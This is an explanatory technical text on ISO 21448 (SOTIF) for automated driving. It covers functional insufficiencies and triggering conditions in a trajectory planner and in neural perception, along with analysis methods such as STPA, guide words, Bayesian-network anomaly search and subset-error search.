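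If the engineer had instead required 30 m and the detector reached only 20 m, the crash would be the same, but the cause would be a performance insufficiency. An outside tester, such as IIHS with the three SUVs, cannot tell these cases apart without seeing the requirements. The distinction is also unclear where the specification is vague or consists mainly of training data, as is common for learned components.

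### A trajectory planner without learning

The split is easier to apply to software that follows rules written by engineers. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach examine a trajectory planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Their planner is a generic design for German motorways, for functions ranging from level 2 lane centring to a level 4 motorway pilot.

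The planner uses model predictive control (MPC). Every 50 milliseconds, it uses a mathematical model of the car to predict how different steering, drive and braking inputs would move the car over the next 6 seconds. A numerical solver searches for the inputs with the lowest total cost. Leaving the centre of the lane, coming close to an obstacle and changing the inputs abruptly all add to the cost, while progress along the road reduces it. The solution must also satisfy constraints that rule out collisions and skidding. The planner must deliver its trajectory within 30 milliseconds.

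Conrad and Schildbach assume that the planner receives accurate maps, a complete list of objects and reliable predictions of their movement, so the dangers they find don't depend on a perception error. They also exclude software faults. If the solver marked an invalid solution as valid, that fault would fall under ISO 26262.

They then apply analysis methods from ISO 21448 to the ODD, the architecture and the algorithm, and identify 14 numbered insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions, some with several variants. They don't sort the insufficiencies into specification and performance insufficiencies, but the table does this for six of them, using the counterfactual test.

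| Insufficiency | Triggering condition | Kind | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner cannot form a lane for police and ambulances | Traffic jam | Specification | Special driving mode |
| Planner cannot avoid an obstacle by driving between two lanes or on the hard shoulder | Obstacle that requires such a manoeuvre | Specification | Special driving mode with relaxed lane constraints |
| Six-second prediction is too short for the car to stop | Stationary obstacle just beyond the prediction, with no room to swerve | Specification | Lower maximum speed in the ODD |
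| Planner disregards traffic behind the car | Vehicle following too closely | Specification | Higher cost for hard braking, and tuning that includes the distance behind |
| Solver takes longer than 30 milliseconds | Obstacle that appears suddenly | Performance | More computing time in exceptional cases |
| Solver fails although a safe trajectory may exist | None known | Performance | Backup planner with a different solver |

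The last of these is only a potential insufficiency in ISO's sense, since nobody has identified a condition that activates it.

The short prediction shows why a better implementation doesn't always help. The car can stop within the 6 seconds only if its speed is no higher than

v<sub>max</sub> = N × t<sub>s</sub> × a,

where N is the number of prediction steps (120), t<sub>s</sub> the length of a step (0.05 s) and a the deceleration that the road allows. The original ODD permitted 130 km/h, which requires a deceleration of 6 m/s². A dry road normally allows that. But the ODD also permitted friction coefficients down to 0.15, at which a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s². The maximum speed is then about 32 km/h. A perfect solver would have the same problem, because the specification combined a 6-second prediction with speeds and road surfaces that need a longer one. Conrad and Schildbach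 tie the maximum speed to the available braking, and propose a higher minimum friction value. They also raise the minimum temperature from −20 °C to +4 °C to exclude snow and ice.

Another specification insufficiency comes from a minimum-distance constraint that is too strict. If a faster car cuts in, it may briefly be closer than the minimum distance. The planner then finds no permitted trajectory, even though the gap is already growing. The proposed solution is to relax the minimum distance temporarily when the car in front is faster.

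The missed deadline is a performance insufficiency, since the danger would disappear if the planner always delivered within 30 milliseconds. The proposed remedy in effect relaxes this requirement instead of making the solver faster. The planner keeps the first four steps of its previous trajectory unchanged, which gives the solver up to 180 milliseconds when it needs them. This raises the planner's reaction time to 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 7.2 m. Conrad and Schildbach consider this reaction time sufficient because human drivers typically need 600 to 1,000 milliseconds.

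They also add a backup planner that runs continuously on a separate computer. It uses a different solver and a more accurate tyre model, and it disregards traffic rules and comfort. It takes over in certain emergencies when the main planner finds no solution. If both fail, the surrounding system has to respond with its own emergency planner.

Conrad and Schildbach report no measurements of the effect of any of these changes. They revised the planner only on paper and recommend an extensive simulation study as future work, so it is unknown how much safer the new design would be, or whether switching between the two planners would create new dangers. They also leave some problems unsolved, such as the possibility that the planner may wait indefinitely where two lanes merge and the right of way is unclear. They suggest planning that models how other drivers react, but this is still a research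 topic.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) objects that ISO 21448 has general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies, which can arise because developers don't know what behaviour the environment requires. This objection seems too strong, because the methods the standard recommends include analysing requirements, use cases and scenarios. Conrad and Schildbach found by analysing scenarios that their planner could not form a lane for ambulances. But they note that the standard describes its methods only in very general terms, and they had to brainstorm part of their list. An analyst who had never heard of emergency lanes could easily have missed this insufficiency.

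### Which remedies suit which insufficiency

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 groups the measures developers can take against an unacceptable risk into modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and addressing misuse. The standard's 2019 predecessor uses the same groups and gives examples. The groups are based on what the developer changes, so they don't indicate which measure suits which kind of insufficiency.

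Developers can fix a specification insufficiency directly by changing the specification. They add the missing road sign, set a gap for wet roads or give the planner an emergency-lane mode. Meeting the new requirement may take capabilities that other elements lack. For example, the planner can use its new mode only if the surrounding system recognises a traffic jam that calls for an emergency lane.

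The direct remedy for a performance insufficiency is a better sensor, actuator or algorithm. ISO also suggests moving a sensor or combining different sensor technologies. These measures are not enough on their own if the requirement is wrong, as with the detector required to recognise pedestrians from only 20 m away.

Restricting the function can help with both kinds of insufficiency, because the car then avoids the triggering condition or does less damage when it occurs, but it also makes the function less useful. Conrad and Schildbach's planner is no longer allowed to drive below +4 °C, and it is limited to motorway sections with a game fence because large animals might otherwise run onto the road.

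A restriction of the ODD also has to be enforceable. Koopman and Widen point out that conventional systems often leave this to a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. An autonomous car usually has to keep itself within its ODD, and the sensors it uses for this can have insufficiencies of their own. Some conditions are beyond the car's control. The ODD of the trajectory planner specifies that all vehicles drive forwards, but this doesn't keep a wrong-way driver off the motorway, so Conrad and Schildbach are right to plan for one.

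A developer can also leave the function switched on but limit its authority. In an example from ISO's 2019 document, an emergency braking system uses a radar that can mistake the echo of a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can for an obstacle. The developer limits how long or how hard the car may brake. The radar is no more accurate than before, but a false alarm is less likely to cause a serious rear-end collision. The developer then eliminates all the known false alarms except those from a moving drinks can, and accepts those because they are very rare. The limit can also lengthen the stopping distance when the obstacle is real. If it reduced the maximum deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h would need 19.3 m to stop instead of 12.1 m, not counting any delay.

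Handing over control to the driver works best for performance insufficiencies that the car can detect, such as a snowstorm that blocks all its sensors. ISO requires that the handover be controllable and create no additional risk. A driver who isn't holding the steering wheel may be unable to take over in time, so ISO's lane-keeping example adds a sensor in the wheel and a warning. A handover is little help when a detector misses a pedestrian with no sign of an error, or when the specification omits a situation and nothing triggers a handover request. At level 4 and above, safety can't depend on a driver taking over.

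## Triggering conditions of neural perception and how experts list them

Developers need to know which conditions cause hazardous behaviour before they can sensibly restrict a function or choose a better sensor. Clause 7 of ISO 21448 therefore requires a search for triggering conditions as well as for insufficiencies. This search is harder for a neural network than for a rule-based planner, because no engineer wrote the rules the network uses to recognise a pedestrian.

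### What counts as a triggering condition

ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to either hazardous behaviour or an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. The condition is part of the scenario and activates an insufficiency in the car. Everyday descriptions often merge the two, as in "poor detection at night", which combines a condition (night) with an insufficiency (poor detection). The developer can improve the detection, but can only avoid the condition by keeping the car from driving at night.

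A scenario includes more than the road, because ISO allows a scene to include the state of the car itself, such as its tyre pressure. A dirty windscreen can therefore be a triggering condition. Several conditions may also have to coincide. Dirt might build up on the windscreen for weeks without any effect, until low sun scatters in it and hides a pedestrian. The triggering condition is then the dirt and the sun together, and it has no exact starting moment.

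The developer specifies the limits of the ODD, but whether something is a triggering condition depends on how a particular car reacts to it. Glare can activate an insufficiency well inside the ODD. A developer may also exclude heavy rain as a precaution although the detector would cope with it, and the rain is then outside the ODD but not a triggering condition. Leaving the ODD can still cause problems. Becker and colleagues list the case in which the weather or the road changes so suddenly that the system reaches its limit earlier than expected, which may leave the driver too little time to take over.

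Switching the system on outside its ODD is direct misuse, and therefore a potential triggering condition, even if the car has a positioning function that should have prevented the activation. Misuse may also be only part of the triggering condition. For example, a motorway function used in town might cause no trouble until the car reaches a stop sign.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. It is less clear whether it excludes a sticker designed to make a network misread a stop sign, because the attacker never touches the car's software. ISO assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, so the answer depends on whether a weakness of the network counts as such a vulnerability. If a football fan puts a club sticker on the same sign and the network misreads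 it, the sticker is an ordinary triggering condition. The same insufficiency could cause both errors, so developers have good reason to study attacks on perception even where ISO 21448 doesn't require it.

### STEAM's four groups of conditions

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM model sorts scenario conditions by whether they affect the driving system's input and whether they affect the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. The table uses their examples for a car with a camera, except in the bottom right cell.

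| | Affects whether the behaviour causes harm | Does not affect this |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the input** | Presence of an obstacle ahead | Colour of the obstacle |
| **Does not affect the input** | Road friction | Colour of a house outside the sensors' view |

According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, only conditions that affect the input can be triggering conditions, but not all such conditions are. For example, an obstacle's colour may or may not be the reason a detector misses it. The obstacle itself is always part of the triggering condition for a miss, because a detector can only miss an obstacle that is present. Its presence also makes the miss dangerous.

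Analysts can also use the groups to decide what to model at each stage. They need the obstacle and the friction to judge how severe a hazard is, and they also need conditions such as colour to find its causes, but they can ignore the house at both stages.

STEAM's restriction to inputs is narrower than ISO's definition. ISO counts limited actuation as a performance insufficiency, so a wet road can be a triggering condition if it prevents a car from stopping in time, even when all the car's inputs are correct. In STEAM, the wet road only affects the harm. The restriction makes sense for a camera and its detector, because a condition that leaves the image unchanged cannot explain why the detector missed someone in it.

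The same condition can also belong to different groups in different cars. Low sun affects only the camera image in a driverless car, but in a level 2 car it also dazzles the driver, who is supposed to notice the error and brake. It therefore makes harm more likely in two ways.

### How well the definition fits trained networks

A parked lorry that hides a pedestrian hides them from the camera every time, but in low sun the detector may miss one pedestrian and recognise the next. Its results vary because "low sun" covers many different images, and the detector fails on only some of them. The network itself is not random, since after training it normally gives the same output for identical images.

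ISO defines a triggering condition as an "initiator", which suggests a cause that always has its effect. However, a note to the definition requires only the "ability to initiate" the reaction, so low sun qualifies even if it only sometimes causes a dangerous miss. The definition still needs a minimum effect, because almost any condition will change a network's miss rate slightly.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian for a dangerous length of time in one of 10,000 encounters in ordinary daylight, and in one of 100 in low sun. If the encounters are otherwise comparable, about 99 of every 100 misses in low sun would not have happened in ordinary daylight. It is then reasonable to call low sun the triggering condition, even though 99 percent of encounters in low sun involve no such miss. If low sun only doubled the rate, half of the misses would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell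 which half. The developer would then have to decide, based on the added risk, whether to list low sun as a triggering condition.

Even establishing that a condition has an effect can take more data than researchers have. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) treat rain and long distance as potential triggering conditions for a neural lidar detector. They trained several copies of the network on each of two public datasets. Their software rejects a detection if the copies' estimates of the object's position differ too much, or if their confidence scores for its existence are too low. The rejection threshold is meant to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit. They chose this threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged in another, such as rain.

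Successive frames are not independent, but when each was treated as independent evidence, some thresholds that had met the limit in clear weather or at short range exceeded it in rain or at long range. When whole recordings were counted instead, neither collection contained enough recordings to show that any target limit was met, and no result showed that a limit was exceeded. Rain and distance therefore remain only potential triggering conditions on this stricter count.

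Patel and Jung measured wrong detections, such as cars that don't exist, but not missed ones. However, filtering out wrong detections can also cause missed ones. In the frame-based analysis, the thresholds that still met the limit in the new condition also rejected most of the correct detections, and each correct detection rejected leaves a real car out of the planner's input.

Other misses may depend on details too fine for any practical scenario description. A network might miss a pedestrian because the edge of a sleeve happens to line up with a railing in the background, and recognise the same person a step later. The definition of a triggering condition still applies in principle, because the positions of the sleeve, the railing and the camera are all facts about the scene. But if people can't name the condition, the developer can't exclude it from the ODD or look for more examples of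 it, and can only measure how often such misses occur.

Retraining a network can change its triggering conditions. A condition is a triggering condition only in relation to an insufficiency, and a trained network's insufficiencies lie in its weights, which retraining changes. If engineers add training images of people in reflective strips, the strips may stop causing misses, but the new weights may also cause misses in conditions that the old network handled well. Changing a rule-based planner can have side effects too, but engineers can read the changed rule and work out which situations it affects, whereas with a network they have to test again. The definition of a triggering condition still applies after retraining, but a list of triggering conditions is valid only for the version of the network that the developer analysed. After retraining, it is safest to treat every entry as "potential"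 until new tests confirm it, and to search for new conditions.

### The Clause 7 analysis

The analysis starts from the hazards the developer identified under Clause 6. Analysts can leave out any hazard in the lowest class for severity or controllability. For the rest, they look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, estimate how likely these are to lead to the hazard, and compare the risk with the acceptance criteria. According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary, the step ends with a decision on whether SOTIF seems achievable without further changes to the function.

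The clause has separate headings for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse. It has no heading for perception algorithms, so a developer has to decide where a neural detector belongs. It is best to analyse the detector separately from the camera, because the detector can miss a pedestrian even in a good image.

Analysts can look for triggering conditions by taking a known limitation of a component, such as a camera's sensitivity to glare, and asking which driving situations would expose it. They can also take a condition from a scenario, such as low sun, and ask which components it would affect. Becker and colleagues used both approaches in their study of a level 3 "highway chauffeur", a generic system that keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes on motorways. They first listed the known limitations of its sensors and algorithms, then used their 210 scenario variables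 to search for further causes.

They identified four vehicle-level hazards: leaving the lane or the road, changing into an occupied lane, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system. They found 81 potential triggering events for these hazards, a term taken from the 2019 document they relied on.

| Source of the triggering event | Number |
|---|---|
| Camera | 10 |
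| Radar | 6 |
| Satellite positioning and maps | 4 |
| Algorithms | 35 |
| System as a whole | 4 |
| Interface between driver and system | 12 |
| Driver's recognition, judgement and actions | 10 |

The analysts ran no simulations or tests, and they present the events as examples, not as a complete list.

Many of the entries are not triggering conditions in the sense used here. All ten camera entries mention something in the scene, such as covered lane markings, shadows or black ice. But five of the seven entries for the algorithm that locates the lane describe only an error or a delay. For example, the algorithm "may incorrectly determine the edges of features", which is an output insufficiency. The other two give a possible cause, such as skid marks that look like lane lines. Working out what on the road would cause an algorithm's output to be wrong is much harder than thinking of ways it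 could be wrong, and it is harder still with a neural network.

The study also raised the question of how detailed each entry should be. Becker and colleagues show how one entry, that the camera may not detect lane markings with low contrast, could be split into several narrower ones, including raised reflective studs, short markings in a construction zone, and a change from asphalt to concrete. The 2019 document gives no clear guidance on which level to use. Its examples range from "special road conditions" that cause radar echoes to heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. A list of broad entries is easier to complete but gives testers few specifics, while the number of possible narrow entries is practically unlimited. One expert told Becker and colleagues that the expert's organisation writes both kinds.

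### Guide words and lists of factors

Analysts apply guide words to the intended behaviour so that they don't rely only on what comes to mind. This technique comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an established method for finding deviations from a plan. For braking, "no" means the car doesn't brake, "less" means it brakes too gently, and "more" means it brakes too hard. The 2019 document also has guide words for misuse, such as "false recognition", "judgement error" and "slip". Becker and colleagues used these to identify cases such as a driver who mistakes another system's warning for one from the highway chauffeur.

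Analysts use guide words to identify deviations, then draw candidate causes from lists of scenario factors. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a list from the MASA project with five groups: the environment, the infrastructure, communication and other interference, other road users, and the behaviour of the car itself. ISO also provides a list of factors, but Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer point out in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) that it is not exhaustive and comes without a concrete method for finding new triggering conditions.

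Crash records are another source of factors. Becker and colleagues drew on the codes in FARS, the US database of fatal crashes, which include erratic driving by others. This led them to a problem with lane-centring systems, which may follow the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing and swerve if it swerves. They suggest comparing the path of the vehicle ahead with landmarks beside the road.

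But crash records mostly show what is difficult for human drivers. A list of such factors is a useful start for a neural detector, but it can mislead. FARS has a code for pedestrians and cyclists who are hard to see, so an analyst who uses it will probably consider dark clothing. Reflective strips would then look like the solution, but in the IIHS tests they stopped the Honda and the Mazda from braking at all.

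### System-theoretic process analysis

ISO also suggests system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as problems of control and not only of failed parts. Analysts first define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the system as a control structure, showing which part commands which and what feedback the commanding part receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in a particular context. Finally, they write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur.

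STPA uses one term, causal factors, for both triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires every loss scenario to include at least one of each. It also accepts an unsafe control action as hazardous behaviour only if the whole vehicle performs it. It takes this distinction from *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023), which proposed adding a fifth step to identify triggering conditions.

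Their example is a driverless shuttle approaching a bus stop in Braunschweig. It should keep to its lane and stop for a waiting passenger. Applying the guide words "provided incorrectly" to this manoeuvre gives a shuttle that leaves its lane and mounts the kerb, where it could hit the passenger. The analysts work back through the control structure to a possible explanation, in which snow covers the kerb and the control software relies on the false assumption that kerbs are always visible. The snow is the triggering condition and the assumption is the insufficiency. Applying "not provided" to another part of the specification gives a shuttle that stops where there is no valid bus stop, which could surprise the traffic behind it.

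The example also shows that an insufficiency can be named without being classified. Elsewhere in the paper, Ahlbrecht and colleagues describe the same insufficiency both as insufficient perception of lanes and as a vehicle "not designed to handle covered curb stones". The first description suggests a performance insufficiency and the second a specification insufficiency.

For neural perception, the main limitation of STPA is the level of detail in the control structure. If the structure shows the detector as a single box that sends an object list to the planner, analysts can ask what would happen if the list were wrong, but the diagram doesn't help them identify which images would cause the error. Ahlbrecht and colleagues focused on triggering conditions at the vehicle level and say that finding those of individual elements, such as conditions that cause radar reflections, would require a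 more detailed structure. Engineers can add the physics of reflection for a radar, but it is not clear what they could add for a network with millions of weights.

### A worked row for low sun

The following constructed example uses the level 2 car from earlier, which travels at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian 40 m ahead. This time it is evening and the car is driving towards the sun. Analysts could record the case like this:

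| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Elements | Front camera and neural pedestrian detector |
| Deviation | "No" detection of a pedestrian in the car's path |
| Potential triggering condition | Clear sky, sun less than 10° above the horizon and within 20° of the direction of travel, pedestrian in front of the bright area |
| Potential insufficiency of the camera | Glare overexposes part of the image |
| Potential insufficiency of the detector | Poor recognition of people against the light |
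| Output insufficiency | No pedestrian in the object list for more than 36 consecutive frames |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car does not brake in time |
| Conditions for harm | Pedestrian stays in the path, and the driver does not brake |
| Possible measures | Camera that handles a wider range of brightness, radar that can start braking alone, more training images against the light, lower speed when the image is overexposed |

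The row lists two insufficiencies because low sun can affect both the camera and the detector. If the pixels around the pedestrian are completely white, the information is lost before it reaches the network, and more training images can't recover it. If the pedestrian is visible as a dark outline, the camera has captured enough information and the insufficiency is in the detector. An analyst who wrote only "camera affected by glare" might choose a better camera and leave the detector's insufficiency unsolved.

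The angles are guesses that tests would have to replace with measured limits, but they allow a rough estimate of how often the condition occurs. At 50° latitude around the equinoxes, the sun is below 10° for about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset, or two of twelve daylight hours. If the car is equally likely to travel in every direction, it faces within 20° of the sun for one ninth of that time, which is about 2 percent of daytime driving before allowing for clouds and buildings. A commuter who drives west every evening will encounter low sun much more often.

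At level 2, the analysts might count on the driver to brake, but the sun that overexposes the camera image is also shining in the driver's eyes. The car can measure overexposure, however, so it could slow down whenever a large part of the image is white, even if the detector reports nothing unusual. This wouldn't help with a pedestrian whose outline is clearly visible but whom the detector doesn't recognise.

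Every insufficiency and triggering condition in the row remains "potential" until a test shows that low sun can cause the car to brake too late.

### The collision-avoidance study

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues filled in rows of this kind for a driverless test robot. The robot brakes when its four lidars detect an object within a minimum distance. Its deliberately simple ODD is a one-way road with dry asphalt, clear weather and a stationary object at the end.

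The researchers built a database of potential triggering conditions from ISO's list and a British standard. It branches from broad categories such as weather into rain, snow and fog, and then into light, medium and heavy. They added one condition at a time to the ODD and discussed how it would affect the robot's sensing, decisions and brakes. They published three rows:

| Condition | Expected effect | Hazard | Suggested measure |
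|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, visibility below 500 m | Lidar range falls below the distance to the object | Collision | Add radar |
| Heavy fog, visibility below 200 m | Lidar detects fog as an object | Braking without cause | Better algorithms and additional sensors |
| Heavy rain, more than 7.6 mm an hour | Wet road lengthens the braking distance | Collision | Detect rain and brake earlier |

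The rain row can be checked with the study's own formula for the minimum distance,

d<sub>min</sub> = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b),

where v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time and b the braking deceleration. With the study's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the robot starts to respond at about 40 m. If it holds its speed during the response time, it needs 33 m to stop on a dry road. But if the wet road allows only 3 m/s², it needs 46 m and hits the object at about 21 km/h, although the lidars detected it correctly. This is the kind of condition that STEAM doesn't count as a triggering condition and ISO's definition does.

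Snow, fog and rain lie outside the robot's ODD, so the study shows where the robot would need protection if the weather changed or the developer wanted to extend the ODD. It doesn't look for triggering conditions in clear weather, such as low sun or objects with an unusual surface. The researchers also examined only one condition at a time in the first iteration, so they could identify the cause of each hazard. This is sensible for a start, but it misses combinations. Low sun and a road still wet after rain might each be harmless for a camera, but together they can produce a dazzling reflection.

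### What expert lists miss

Experts can list only the conditions they can imagine and describe. Ahlbrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their method depends on expert knowledge and that nobody can guarantee a complete list for a vehicle in open traffic. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) similarly concludes that the real world has too many triggering conditions to cover manually.

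Systems based on machine learning may behave inconsistently with similar inputs, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) warn in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, their review of 51 papers on SOTIF. A longer list of triggering conditions won't remove this difficulty. Two evening scenes with the same sun, road and clothing would have identical entries in every field of the worked row, yet the detector could recognise the pedestrian in one and miss them in the other.

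Language models might give experts a wider range of ideas. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that such models complete STPA tasks with high accuracy, and offer a free tool for doing so. In a larger test with more mixed results, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.5, against expert analyses of 1,000 industrial cases under ISO 26262. Given a few worked examples, the models identified the people at risk almost as well as the experts, scoring 0.96 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the best score for linking the hazardous event to the details of the driving situation was 0.20. A frequent error was leaving out a safety-relevant detail of the situation.

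The models were also poor at rating risk. They made the dangerous mistake of assigning no safety integrity level when the experts had required one, and asking them to write out their reasoning first raised the share of such cases from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. All of the cases concerned a car that accelerates because of a fault, so the study doesn't test whether language models can find triggering conditions. Still, that task depends on connecting a specific detail of the scene to a dangerous outcome. For now, it seems best to use the models to suggest entries and leave the ratings to people. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) proposes rules for this kind of use. The model must state its confidence in each entry, give its evidence and mark anything it has only inferred, and a domain expert then reviews the result.

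*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* uses language models to turn conditions such as clutter or a narrow passage into layouts that a simulator can run. A failure in the simulator is better evidence of a triggering condition than an entry in a table. The framework describes each scene as symbols on a coordinate grid, not as a realistic image, so a layout can place a pedestrian behind an obstacle but contains no glare. This makes the framework better suited to finding triggering conditions for navigation software than for a neural detector.

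## Finding triggering conditions from data and tests

Expert lists and STPA results include only conditions that somebody thought of. A condition that nobody listed can still show up in recorded data as detector failures in scenes where every listed condition is favourable. Adee and colleagues developed a procedure for finding such scenes and tried it on a neural network that detects vehicles in lidar data.

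### Scenes that the known conditions don't explain

The procedure starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow a direct influence. Each node has a table with the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The experts' first diagram had seven variables. The weather influences the road surface and the light, which both influence reflections. Whether the detector misses a vehicle depends on reflections, occlusion (another object hides part of the vehicle) and truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's view).

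The search has five steps:

1. Fill in the tables from a random 80 percent of the data. Each entry is a simple proportion. If the detector missed 20 of 1,000 fully visible vehicles without reflections, the probability of a miss in those conditions is 2 percent.
2. For each vehicle in the remaining 20 percent, look up how probable the actual outcome was. The p-value is the share of vehicles in the first group whose outcome was at least as improbable.
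3. Flag a scene if more than 5 percent of its vehicles have a p-value below 5 percent.
4. Show the flagged scenes to experts, who either name a new condition that could explain the result or put it down to chance.
5. Add the new condition to the diagram, fill in the tables again and repeat the test. If the number of flagged scenes falls, the condition helps to explain the misses.

Four lidars on the roof of a test car recorded the data, mostly on European motorways. Adee and colleagues report about 20,000 entries in the dataset, but their counts by road type add up to 200,508, of which only 863 are urban. They counted a labelled vehicle as missed when no object reported by the detector matched it.

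On average, the test flagged 3.7 percent of the scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts looked at 62 scenes flagged for missed vehicles and found at least one new condition in 33 of them. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, the vehicle's activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer 5 times. They also found eight labelling errors, which are defects in the test data, not triggering conditions.

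Some of the 29 unexplained scenes are probably false alarms, because a single improbable outcome exceeds the 5 percent limit in a scene with fewer than 20 vehicles.

Adee and colleagues then tested the conditions for which they had labels, and also whether truncation belonged in the diagram at all:

| Change to the diagram | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
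| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity influences misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Type of road influences misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer influences misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density plausibly affects occlusion, since vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. The first row suggests that it also causes misses in some other way, but Adee and colleagues concede that a third variable missing from the diagram could be responsible. The result for road type is inconclusive because there were so few urban data.

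Cars on a trailer are arguably the most useful discovery, because an expert could easily leave them off a list. But the dataset had no label for them, so the finding remained a hypothesis. The method also assumes that the rare scenes are in the test data and not in the data used to fill in the tables. A random split doesn't ensure this, and if a rare condition is common enough in both sets, its misses no longer look improbable.

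### Weak subsets of the test data

Engineers can also search the test data directly for a subset with an unusually high miss rate. The subset needs a description, such as "pedestrians in dark clothing, partly hidden", because a group of all missed pedestrians doesn't show why they were missed. Few image collections come with such descriptions, and writing them by hand is expensive.

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) labelled pedestrians using a second neural network, CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. They cropped each pedestrian out of the street images and had CLIP choose between descriptions such as "young" and "adult", or "bright" and "dark" clothing. They then used a search program called SliceLine to compare the vision model's error rates for all single attributes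 and all pairs of attributes.

SliceLine ranks subsets by a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small size. With the settings that Gannamaneni and colleagues used, the score is

0.95 × (e<sub>S</sub>/e − 1) − 0.05 × (N/n − 1),

where e<sub>S</sub> is the error rate in the subset, e the overall error rate, n the size of the subset and N that of the whole test set. The size penalty is a problem for rare triggering conditions. If a subset contains 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and has three times the average miss rate, its score is 1.90 − 2.45 = −0.55, lower than that of a subset with no weakness that contains half of all pedestrians. Engineers who want to find something as unusual as reflective strips would have to reduce the penalty, and would then get more false alarms from small subsets.

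CLIP's labels are often wrong. In street images from the BDD100k collection, it recognised only about 30 percent of the people in bright clothing. Wrong labels mix the two groups and make their miss rates look more alike than they are. To correct for this, people checked 60 images per attribute. Let p be the share of "dark clothing" labels that are right and q the share of "bright clothing" labels that are right. If the measured miss rates of the two labelled groups are e<sub>dark</sub> and e<sub>bright</sub>, the corrected miss rate for dark clothing is

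(q × e<sub>dark</sub> − (1 − p) × e<sub>bright</sub>) / (p + q − 1).

With p = 0.8, q = 0.9 and measured rates of 5 and 2 percent, the corrected rate is 5.9 percent. The correction becomes unreliable when p + q is close to 1, because the labels then carry almost no information about the clothing. For "blurry" in BDD100k, p was 0.71 and q was 0.48, so a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate for blurry pedestrians becomes a 2.5-point error in the corrected rate.

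The formula also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. A pedestrian in poor light may be hard for both, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption did not always hold. They checked the effect on 202,599 portraits that already had reliable labels, using an image classifier that often failed to recognise people in hats. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38 to 61 percent, closer to the true rate of 69 percent. But for people in hats without a beard, it raised the estimate from 33 to 69 percent, when the true rate was 51 percent. Gannamaneni and colleagues regard overestimates as the safer mistake, which is reasonable if somebody will check the search results.

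The object detector Faster R-CNN had an average error rate of about 5.7 percent on pedestrians in the BDD100k street images, but a corrected rate of 22 percent in the worst of its five top-ranked subsets, which contained 14 percent of the pedestrians. For a model that assigns each pixel of the Cityscapes street images to a class, the corresponding rates were 1.5 and 10.5 percent. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak subsets for both models. A third model, tested on railway images, had a corrected rate of 100 percent in its worst subset, but the correction can overshoot, so this figure is best treated with caution.

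Gannamaneni and colleagues left out pedestrians who appeared small in the image, partly because size would otherwise have dominated the results, so the findings don't cover most distant pedestrians. They also searched only attributes chosen in advance, which included whether clothing was bright or dark but not whether it had reflective strips. If the Honda and the Mazda in the IIHS tests had used one of these detectors, the search would not have identified the strips as a triggering condition, even with perfect labels.

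Other methods need no list of attributes. They group images by the similarity of a network's internal representations and look for groups with many errors. These methods could find weaknesses that no expert anticipated, but it is often hard to tell what the images in a group have in common. In the portrait test, the highest-ranked group from DOMINO, one such method, contained 64 percent of all the errors and was too mixed to suggest a specific cause.

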